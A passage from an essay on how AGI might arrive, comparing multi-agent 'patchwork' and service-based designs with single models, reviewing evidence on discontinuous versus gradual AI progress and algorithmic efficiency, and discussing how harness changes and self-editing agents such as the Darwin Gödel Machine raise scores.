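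A patchwork AGI could therefore arrive gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when somebody adds a better orchestrator to existing agents. It might not need an orchestrator if agents can buy the skills they lack from each other. People could also fill some of the gaps, and if the agents set the goals and hire humans only for narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

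They propose to recognise it by checking whether the group routinely solves problems that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of work. The test is sensible, and it gets harder to pass as the members improve. One agent with a search tool and somewhere to run code can often do all four jobs in the financial report by itself, in which case the group has no ability that its best member lacks.

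### The case for one model

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) two months after Drexler's report. He looked back over seventy years of AI and concluded that general methods able to use more computation beat methods based on human knowledge by a large margin.

In chess, most researchers had tried to program what people understand about the game, but the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later, though the programs also learned by self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Neural networks later beat hand-designed methods of finding edges and shapes in pictures.

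Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. Adding human knowledge always helps at first, so researchers keep doing it. Eventually the improvement levels off, and the added knowledge can make it harder to switch to a method that would benefit from faster computers. He thinks people should build in only methods that let a system discover things for itself, mainly search and learning.

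The lesson doesn't directly favour one model over many, because every service in Drexler's network could be learned, and a search could find the best way to connect them. It counts against whatever people design by hand, which in the drug trial includes the list of services, the boundaries between them and the messages they send.

Shah objected more directly that end-to-end learning had already beaten structured approaches in vision and language, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. In end-to-end learning, developers train one model on the whole task instead of designing and joining separate parts. Shah agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured systems need less computation and people can usually build them sooner. But he expected an integrated system to gradually replace the services for any particular task once there was enough computation, data and model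 capacity. If so, a network of services could always be doing the newest and hardest tasks, while integrated systems did most tasks better.

### Tasks that don't come apart

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that many complex tasks don't divide easily into separate subtasks.

The drug trial shows a mild form of this problem. Suppose a higher dose would raise the expected difference from 4 points to 5, but would also raise the drop-out rate from 20% to 40%. The trial would then need 63 patients per group to finish, so it would have to start with 105 per group instead of the original 123. A dosing service designed to limit drop-outs would reject the higher dose, although it makes the trial smaller. The coordinator can fix this by sending the numbers round the services again, because the services can express the relevant information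 as numbers.

Ngo's own example poses a harder problem. While writing about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind. It drew on conversations, essays and much of his general knowledge, and it changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how a network would split that understanding between services, or how one service could hold it and pass it in a useful form to another that wrote the essay.

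Ngo added that people use most of the same faculties for most tasks. If a hundred services all need to follow an argument, teaching each one separately is wasteful, and a developer would do better to merge them. Combining services to do something new also requires a broad understanding of the world, so the system that coordinates them might end up as the general intelligence, with the services as its tools.

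In an email that Shah quotes, Drexler replied that a single general agent looks simpler and more efficient only because its mechanism is hidden. If designing a trial involves pharmacology and statistics, then one model that designs trials must somehow do both. Drexler also had some evidence that large learned systems divide up their work. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues built a translation model that contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a manager that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts all started with the same design, but during training they came to specialise in different, often peculiar, aspects of grammar and meaning.

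This is good evidence that division of labour is useful, but weaker evidence for Drexler's network, because no person decided what the experts should specialise in. Ngo had already accepted that an AGI might be modular inside. He objected to requiring people to specify, or even understand, what each module does, because he thought systems built that way would lose to ones that learned how to divide the work themselves.

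Some designs fall between a network of specialised services and one trained model. A commenter on Shah's post imagined a language service that supports several others, including translation and spelling correction, and learns from the errors they send back. Shah broadly agreed this was possible, but expected the shared parts to become harder for people to interpret as the services adapted to each other.

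Who sets the boundaries between parts matters a lot for gradual growth. The hospital can replace its drop-out predictor without changing anything else because someone defined the predictor's inputs and outputs. Nobody defined these for an expert inside a trained model, and the rest of the model has learned to depend on that expert's quirks. A learned division of labour may work better when training ends but be harder to extend one part at a time.

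### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

A team of agents usually does more computation than one agent, and that alone can make it perform better. Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled for this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by giving each system the same maximum number of reasoning tokens.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let *Y* be the right answer to a question about a contract, *C* the full contract, and *M* a summary that one agent writes for another. The summary comes from the contract, so it can't hold more information about the answer than the contract does:

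I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

Here I(*Y*; *C*) measures how much seeing the contract reduces uncertainty about the answer. A perfect reader with the contract will therefore do at least as well as a perfect reader with the summary. Real models are not perfect readers, and a good summary may help one that misses details in a long document. The argument also assumes that the single agent has everything the team has. A specialist with a private database adds information that isn't in *C*, and this case matters most for a patchwork.

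Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several linked facts. In one setup, agents work in a chain, each completing one step and passing on its result. The researchers also tried agents with different roles (such as solver and sceptic), agents that debate, and agents that answer independently before a judge picks one answer. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

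| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single agent | Chain | Different roles | Debate | Judge picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens the models could hardly reason. From 500 tokens upwards the single agent had the best average, though at 10,000 most of the teams did nearly as well. Teams sometimes did better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, debate scored 47.0% on the harder set of questions at 5,000 tokens, compared with 41.9% for the ordinary single agent. Some of that gap came from the instructions, because a single agent told to first consider the question's ambiguities scored 45.5%.

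Teams also did better when the input was badly damaged. With 30% of the words replaced by random ones, the single agent was still ahead of the chain, but at 70% the chain was clearly better. The single agent stayed ahead when irrelevant sentences were added. So a team may help when a model can't identify which parts of its input are reliable, but length or clutter alone may not be enough to justify using one.

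The two designs also failed on different questions. Of 1,175 questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash, both got 265 right, the single agent alone got another 124, and the chain alone got 72. Choosing the right answer whenever either design had it would have raised the score to 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent. Achieving that gain would require a reliable way to choose between their answers.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports the opposite result. A single attempt at each question scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times as much computation, a vote among repeated attempts by one model reached 68.7%, a debate reached 70.0%, and a mixture of five models that built on each other's answers reached 71.4%. The mixture was still improving at the largest size tested, while voting and debate had levelled off.

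Part of the conflict may come from how the single agent used its budget. Tran and Kiela let it think for longer, whereas in the other study it made separate attempts or revised its own answer. The differences between designs are also small compared with those between models. On the easier questions at 1,000 tokens, replacing Qwen3-30B with Gemini 2.5 Pro raised Tran and Kiela's single agent from 25% to 68%. No rearrangement of agents in either study had a comparable effect.

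Programming is probably a better test of teamwork, because different agents can write different parts of a large program. Samway and D'souza (2026) found in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* that teams beat single agents on long software tasks but cost three to seven times as much. This doesn't show whether a single agent with seven times the budget would have done as well.

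Their comparisons between teams are more encouraging for specialisation. A mixed team of 17 agents came within 1.4 points of a strong team of five identical agents and cost 70% less. The results depended on which jobs the cheap models did. A strong lead agent with cheap planners got 47.5% of the improvement that an all-strong team would bring, for 13.9% of the extra cost. Using cheap models to write the code lowered the score.

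More agents don't reliably mean better work. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares one big team with many small ones on the same total budget, and the small teams win. It cites studies in which agents conform to a large majority and settle on compromises worse than their best member's answer. The small teams work separately, and the system keeps the best solution, which again means that something has to recognise it. (Choosing among copies of one model has limits of its own.)

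Most of these teams were copies of one model with the same information. Their results are therefore better evidence about how to organise copies than about Drexler's services or the patchwork, where the members would know different things. The mixed teams come closest to those systems, and they did fairly well.

### What has happened since 2019

In 2019 Drexler doubted that one system could ever generalise across the full range of human knowledge, and wrote that it was hard to imagine what that "could even mean". The idea now has a fairly clear meaning, since one model in *Continual Learning Exam* could make a good start on work from dozens of professions. Translation, Drexler's example of a separate service, is now one of many things a general model does. He had noted that a superb translator would need broad knowledge of the world, and a system with that knowledge turned out to be useful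 for much more than translation.

His critics didn't predict the order of events very well either. Shah expected services to come first, and Ngo thought services would replace people at most difficult jobs well before any single superhuman AGI appeared. But broad models appeared while separate services still did only some of that work. Developers now make many specialised products by adding tools and instructions to a general model.

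Drexler also correctly expected developers to improve AI centrally and release stable versions, which is how most providers handle their models' weights. He expected neural networks to use ordinary software through the same kinds of interface that people use. Agents now do this, although he pictured a network of many separately trained services and the typical agent is built around one large model.

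Sutton's lesson has held up best for the central model. A February 2026 Econlib article counts language models among the successes of scaling, but argues that scale alone is not enough, because people still rate the models' answers during training and check their work in use. It cites a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which scaling raises average quality without removing surprising errors. A reader replied that better learning methods designed by people are no objection to Sutton, which seems right, since he was asking for such methods. Brockman's outdated connectors are a closer match for the pattern Sutton described.

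Networks of agents have grown too, but some of the most impressive are built on one model rather than many specialised services. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. OpenAI credited the proof to one internal model, so the agents were presumably copies of it. Copies can explore many ideas at once, but they all have the abilities that one training process produced.

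Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, instead list large groups of agents as one of four routes from human-level AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new kinds of AI and AI that improves itself. They expect that several of these could happen together. On the group route, each member would already be an AGI when the group formed, so the network would extend general intelligence that had first appeared in a single model.

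## Has AI advanced by many small steps or a few large ones?

The trained models at the centre of most AI systems have improved enormously since 2012, and researchers have made thousands of changes to them, but the number of changes doesn't show how much each one mattered. A 1,000-fold gain in training efficiency, for example, could come from about 72 improvements of 10% each or from three tenfold improvements. Hanson would call the second case lumpy progress. A forecast that AGI will emerge by accumulation looks safer if progress hasn't been lumpy.

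### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. If the best chess program's rating has been rising by 50 points a year, and a new program is 200 points above the trend, that is a discontinuity of four years.

Chess is the group's own example. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years. A fuller study, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, puts it at four years and dates it to 2008. The ratings come from a Swedish association that plays programs against one another on standard hardware, and at about that time the association began running some programs on a much faster computer. Part of the jump therefore had nothing to do with better software. (A strong new program arrived at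 the same moment, and it also jumped on rating lists that hadn't changed their hardware.)

Four years is small by the standards of this research, in which a jump counts as moderate if it is worth 10 years of progress and large if it is worth 100. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 technological trends and identifies ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. For instance, chemical explosives went from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were then about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

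On average, large, clear jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in a trend. The researchers chose many of the trends because someone suspected they contained a jump, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. Neither of the two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a substantial jump.

Steady progress on one measure can also produce a jump on another. Planes flew faster and further almost every year after 1903, but they couldn't compete for the Atlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two pilots managed it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The assistant that can suddenly prepare a court filing after a year of small fixes follows the same pattern.

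### Is AI an exception?

In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson cites a large research literature which finds that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small innovations. He thinks the same has been true of computer science and AI so far. This fits his view that intelligence needs a great many good modules, but his argument for small steps doesn't depend on that view.

Hanson also proposed a test. When each paper's citation count is divided by the average for its field and year, the results have almost the same distribution in most fields. If machine learning depended unusually heavily on a few large advances, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson expected that they wouldn't, but he didn't do the calculation. He later noted that his opponents could argue that citations depend on a paper's rank, not the size of its advance. The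 best paper of the year would then get the same share whether it was slightly better than the next one or a thousand times better. He thought this unlikely, but the test can't settle much until someone rules it out.

Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that used no human knowledge of Go and still played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one big advance shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of the usual size of advances, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of the usual size of earthquakes. He added that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

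AI Impacts argues that even if intelligence rests on one algorithm, finding it would not necessarily be an enormous step, because people have invented plenty of simple things before and large jumps have stayed rare. If researchers already have the algorithm, further progress depends mostly on hardware, which tends to grow steadily. A finished AGI could be copied cheaply, but that doesn't imply a large jump either, because cheap copies of an audio player usually replace players that were only slightly worse.

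One of Hanson's readers raised the first nuclear bomb as a harder case. Many of the improvements behind it added nothing to the size of the explosion by themselves, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. If AGI works like that, progress would look gradual in a count of contributions until the last one was added. One reason to doubt that AI works this way is that its unfinished versions have been useful, while an unfinished bomb is not.

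### What effective compute measures

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computation needed to reach a given result. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains it through effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a laboratory trains one model with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A year later it trains another with four times as many, using better methods and data that reach any given level of performance with a third of the computation. Its effective compute has grown 12-fold (4 × 3), so the new model should be about as good as one trained with the old methods and data using 12 × 10²⁵ operations. Outsiders see how good the new model is, estimate the computation used to train it, and attribute to efficiency whatever improvement the extra computation doesn't explain.

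Ho's best guess is that efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because laboratories often don't publish how much computation they used, and few benchmarks last long enough to compare old models with new ones. One trend line drawn through a handful of models implied a 30,000-fold gain a year. Public data is also too sparse to give a reliable trend for post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

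Even the guess of a tenfold gain per year implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks the gap could come from better training data and from a few design changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computation.

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data, though he also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations from different years. Training was 12 times as efficient with the newest text as with the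 oldest, and 3.7 times as efficient with the newest recipe as with the oldest.

If those two gains multiplied, the newest recipe and text together would be 44 times as efficient as the oldest pair. Patel and Han's joint figure is 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. So the gains seem to overlap quite a lot, though Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent.

The data result is the best evidence here for many small steps, because the improvements came from years of work on scraping and filtering the web. It may not apply to the largest models, however. A small model has limited capacity, so a developer must choose its text carefully, whereas a large one can still benefit from a lot of mediocre text. The experiments also used an easy set of mostly multiple-choice tests, and different data could work better on another benchmark.

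### Two changes that grew with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain in language-model training efficiency that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

The researchers began with a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern parts with older ones. For each part, they measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most parts made little difference. With an older method of encoding word positions, the model needed 1.44 times as much computation, and with an older activation function (the formula that determines how strongly each unit responds), it needed 1.17 times as much.

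These small gains combined to less than expected. Multiplying the separate estimates for four parts predicted a gain of 3.43 times, but when the team changed all four together, the gain was only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than a Model T because nothing else in it suits the engine. Testing one part at a time can therefore exaggerate how much the parts contributed. Even after allowing for better data and other things the team hadn't tested, the small-scale total was about 76 times, far below 22,000.

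The team then trained whole families of models at increasing sizes. One family used the LSTM, a leading design for language models before the transformer, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. Another used a transformer much like the original from 2017. With C for the number of operations, and 1.9 as the loss that no model can get below, the fitted curves are:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

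Early transformer: loss = 1.9 + 74.9/C^0.089

The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as C grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how much computation an LSTM would need to match a transformer. It needs about 6 times as much when the transformer is trained with 10¹⁵ operations, about 60 times as much at 10¹⁸, and about 1,400 times as much at 1.3 × 10²², the computing budget that the study assumes for 2023. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation roughly doubles this ratio.

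Gundlach and colleagues divide the gain at the 2023 scale as follows. Because the gains multiply, the shares make sense only when measured in doublings.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Doublings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

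The second row is the change that Hoffmann's team proposed in 2022 with Chinchilla. The first two rows multiply to about 1,300 times, close to the 1,400 from the fitted curves, and rounding the exponents would probably explain the small difference. The product of all the rows also agrees with the total, although the abstract gives 6,930 times. The paper compares this total with an estimate of 22,000 times, which it describes as growth of 2.83 times a year, but eleven years at that rate would give about 93,000.

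The extrapolation is less certain than the arithmetic. According to Ho, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure lies about five powers of ten beyond them. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860 times, though the same two changes would still account for most of it. Researchers have also spent far longer learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. Similarly, an older training method looked much worse than its replacement for years, until someone found better settings for it.

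Scale-dependence can't be the full explanation either. Ho notes that models recently improved over a year in which training compute barely grew, which better data explains more easily. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

If the result is roughly right, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same design. Their efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twofold relative to a plainer transformer. With LSTMs as the baseline, a chart could therefore show a decade of exponential progress even if nobody had a new idea in that time.

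### Is the transformer one step?

The transformer is by far the largest single step in the table, but it didn't give a 352-fold gain when it was introduced in 2017. On the fitted curves, its advantage is only about sixfold at 10¹⁵ operations, and that advantage grew because laboratories kept buying more chips. Since the gains from this one idea arrived over years, a chart of capability needn't show a sudden jump where the transformer appears.

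The transformer also built on several earlier ideas. In 2014, researchers began adding attention to translation networks so that a model could look back directly at earlier words. Shortcut connections between layers came soon after, as did methods for keeping a network's internal numbers in a stable range. The 2017 design kept these and dropped the running memory. Gundlach and colleagues compare a plain LSTM with the finished transformer, so their figure of 352 reflects the combined effect of all these changes and can't be divided among them.

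Other work made large transformers trainable. Patel and Han argue that later model research helped developers use more computation, without the training run becoming unstable or running out of memory, more than it improved efficiency. A fix of that kind might score close to 1× in a small experiment, but a team whose training run collapses at 10²¹ operations can't benefit from the transformer's advantage at 10²². The 72% therefore includes the value of many small improvements that the method can't detect.

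OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), goes further in *An Alien Mind*, describing new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling" and saying that meaningful ones tend to come to people with access to large amounts of computation. He also traces the GPT models to OpenAI's work on scaling recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, which began before the company had a transformer.

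So the transformer looks like one large idea that many small ones made valuable. It should count as a large idea when we ask whether AGI still needs another of that size, since no number of improvements to the LSTM would have had the same effect if the fitted curves are right. It is a fairly reassuring case for anyone worried about a sudden jump in capability. It gives less support to the idea that AGI could emerge from a growing codebase, because the transformer replaced the LSTM and most of what people had learned about tuning LSTMs was no longer useful.

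### OpenAI's change of view

*How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in 2025, says the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a discontinuous moment, when its systems would go from toy problems to changing the world. By 2025 it expected a series of steadily more useful systems, with the first AGI among them. When OpenAI expected a sudden jump, it thought the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems as though they were dangerous, and it gives its decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 as an example. It now thinks that releasing each system teaches people how to make the next one safe.

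OpenAI knows more about its own models than outsiders do, but it gave no data to support its change of view, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* observes that the new view suits the company's commercial strategy. The change may also be smaller than it sounds. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, gave a different account of the company's past, in which the staged release of GPT-2 was already an example of learning step by step.

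A critic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, found the word "continuous" confusing. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out that forecasters use it for progress that stays on trend, however steep the trend. Continuous progress can therefore be fast. OpenAI expects the transformation to begin within a few years and the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. A series of systems can also include very large steps. In September 2026, Pachocki forecast "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" over the next few years.

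### The predictions and the record

The gradual and breakthrough views can both explain the past if their supporters choose which advances to count, so it is easier to compare the views by their predictions.

| | Gradual view | Breakthrough view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark trends | Scores stay near the trend, though its slope may change | Scores leap far above the trend |
| Gaps between laboratories | Rivals stay close, because no one advance decides the race | Whoever makes the breakthrough pulls far ahead |
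| Warning time | Weaker versions of an ability appear first | The ability arrives with little notice |

Benchmark results mostly favour the gradual view. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in the length of task that models can complete. The earlier index scores are uncertain, especially those from before 2023, so the true change in the index's growth rate could be larger or smaller.

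In AI Impacts' terms, even the arrival of reasoning models was a small jump. Epoch AI scored o1-mini at 136.6 in September 2024 and o1 at 142.7 three months later, a gain that would have taken about nine months at the earlier rate. But Grace found that sharp changes in the rate of progress often come with jumps, and reasoning is the best candidate for a second large idea after the transformer. Hanson asked for two big advances in a row, but the transformer and reasoning models came seven years apart, so they probably don't qualify.

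The most striking recent step is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts it about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a step up, in a field where models were already improving fast.

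Seven months of progress is far less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. That threshold is hard to reach in a field that moves as fast as AI. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a ten-year jump would be a ten-billion-fold improvement. The absence of such a jump is therefore weak evidence that nothing abrupt has happened, and seven months of AI progress can matter more than decades of progress in shipbuilding.

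Gaps between laboratories have also stayed small. In Epoch's scores, the lead passed from OpenAI to Google DeepMind in March 2025 and back to OpenAI in April. DeepSeek came close to o1 within months, apparently with less computation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, describes an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos broke Anthropic's own trend but not the trend across all laboratories. On that reading, Anthropic had gone from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. (The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questions whether the analysis is meaningful.)

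Competing AI companies can stay close even after a large advance if they all learn about the idea behind it. Google researchers published the transformer, so every rival could use it. OpenAI's release of o1 showed other companies that training a model to reason would work. A breakthrough of the same size that stayed secret might put its developer much further ahead, and laboratories now publish less about their methods than they did in 2017.

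The gradual view is weakest on how much warning people would get. Pachocki writes that OpenAI saw the first convincing results from reasoning training in mid-2023, and the public got o1-preview in September 2024. Insiders knew about the change more than a year before outsiders could see it, and by then it was nearly finished. Gundlach and colleagues add that a change whose benefit grows with scale can look modest in a small experiment, so even the researchers who find it may not recognize its importance.

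A trend line gives some warning of roughly what is coming, even if nobody knows which idea will produce it, but it is much less reliable about the date. In early 2026, a bank's security team could have extended Epoch's trend and concluded that it had until about November to prepare for a model as good at exploiting software flaws as Mythos Preview, but that model arrived in April.

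## How far can new software carry an unchanged model?

Developers can improve an AI system without waiting for a new model by rewriting the software around the one they already have. Some people think this is now the main work left before AGI.

In *AGI Requires Systems Engineering, Not Just Model Scaling*, Vinci Rufus argued in 2025 that "AGI is an engineering problem, not a model training problem". Rufus thought that models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini were gaining less and less from brute-force scaling, and that developers should instead combine models with memory, well-managed context and deterministic workflows, in which ordinary code carries out steps the same way every time. The claim about scaling looks weaker now, since OpenAI's largest training run produced Astra the following year. But the argument for engineering doesn't depend on that claim, because software could be the bottleneck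 even while models keep improving.

Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, gives a more detailed version. Chang compares a language model to an ocean full of fish, and thinks that people who call language models a dead end have only seen what turns up when someone casts a net without bait. What's missing is a "coordination layer" that does four jobs:

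- It supplies context that brings out the relevant patterns in the model.
- It checks whether the model's reasoning supports its answer.
- It records commitments and the reasons for them, so that later work can build on them or undo them.
- It coordinates several agents and decides when to assert an answer, revise it or refuse.

Chang's simplest evidence that a few words of context can change what a frozen model does is an arithmetic test. Two examples in the prompt redefined the minus sign as a plus (7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7), and every leading model Chang tested then changed its answer to 8 − 3 from 5 to 11. But the models could already add, so the examples only determined which of two existing skills they used.

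A general problem with the engineering claim, as Torrielli (2025) points out in *AGI is not coming*, is that it assumes the model is already powerful enough and needs only the right scaffold, meaning the software around it. Researchers can test this by changing the scaffold while leaving the model's weights unchanged.

### Astra's two scores

On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest set of puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another with the same weights.

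The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses two features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets long, it also replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

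| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two well-known scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is at least as large at most of the others.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the official harness lowered the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its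 output to a sixth.

This looks much more like an existing ability being unblocked than a new one. The Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games and does no planning. It only gives the model back its earlier work, and OpenAI trains its models to operate that way. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast, as you'd expect if it had been repeating work without it. Astra also wasn't just trying everything, since at maximum effort with the adapter it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

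The table's row for reasoning effort "none" is puzzling, because there should be little or no private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Perhaps compaction contributed more to the gain than the kept reasoning did, but ARC Prize reports the two features only in combination, so it's hard to tell. In the standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, possibly because it then put more of its thinking into the notes.

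The weights mattered at least as much as the harness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models from earlier in 2026. New models therefore raised the best score from under 1% to 62.7% without the better harness. With the same two features, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, although on a different set of games.

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports an even larger jump in its own test, from 30.16% to 99.95% for Anthropic's Opus 5. The company also treats the ability as something the model already had, saying the result highlights "how much intelligence gets left on the table without a harness".

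Software can do more than restore a model's memory. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict where patrols would go, and check its predictions against the game. A program can search thousands of routes without error, which a model can't reliably do without tools. This is closer to new ability than to restored memory, and ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the winner of the first prize for open entries as a small open model that also plays by writing and running Python.

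In that maze game, Astra built up a small codebase as it found out what it needed. But it wrote tools only for that game, and the harness people had built did not change.

### A program that edits itself

An agent that can write programs can also edit its own scaffold. EURISKO similarly edited its own heuristics, but Lenat had to weed out the bad ones. Recent systems use a benchmark to weed out bad changes.

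The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most real software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore test each change, in a loop with five parts:

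1. **Archive.** The system starts with one coding agent, a frozen model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It stores this agent and its working descendants.
2. **Choice of parent.** It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few children.
3. **Self-edit.** The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. This produces a new agent.
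4. **Test.** The new agent tries ten programming tasks, and goes on to more if it does well.
5. **Retention.** If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The second part favors agents with fewer children. Suppose the archive holds three agents. Agent A scores 20% and has four children, B scores 40% and has three, and C scores 30% and has none. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of children. The weights are 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30, so the system picks C 68% of the time and B, the highest scorer, only 23%.

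After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are low by 2026 standards, but the runs used older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini respectively, whose weights did not change.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agent gave itself better ways to view and edit files, a step that checks a patch before submitting it, a way to generate and rank several solutions, and a record of what it had already tried and why that failed. A good engineer could have written any of these changes. They still helped when the researchers swapped in other models, which suggests that their benefit wasn't limited to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

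Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts of the loop removed. It did worse when the original agent made all the edits, so that gains in coding ability couldn't improve later edits. It also did worse without the archive, when each agent had to build on the latest version. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored below their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

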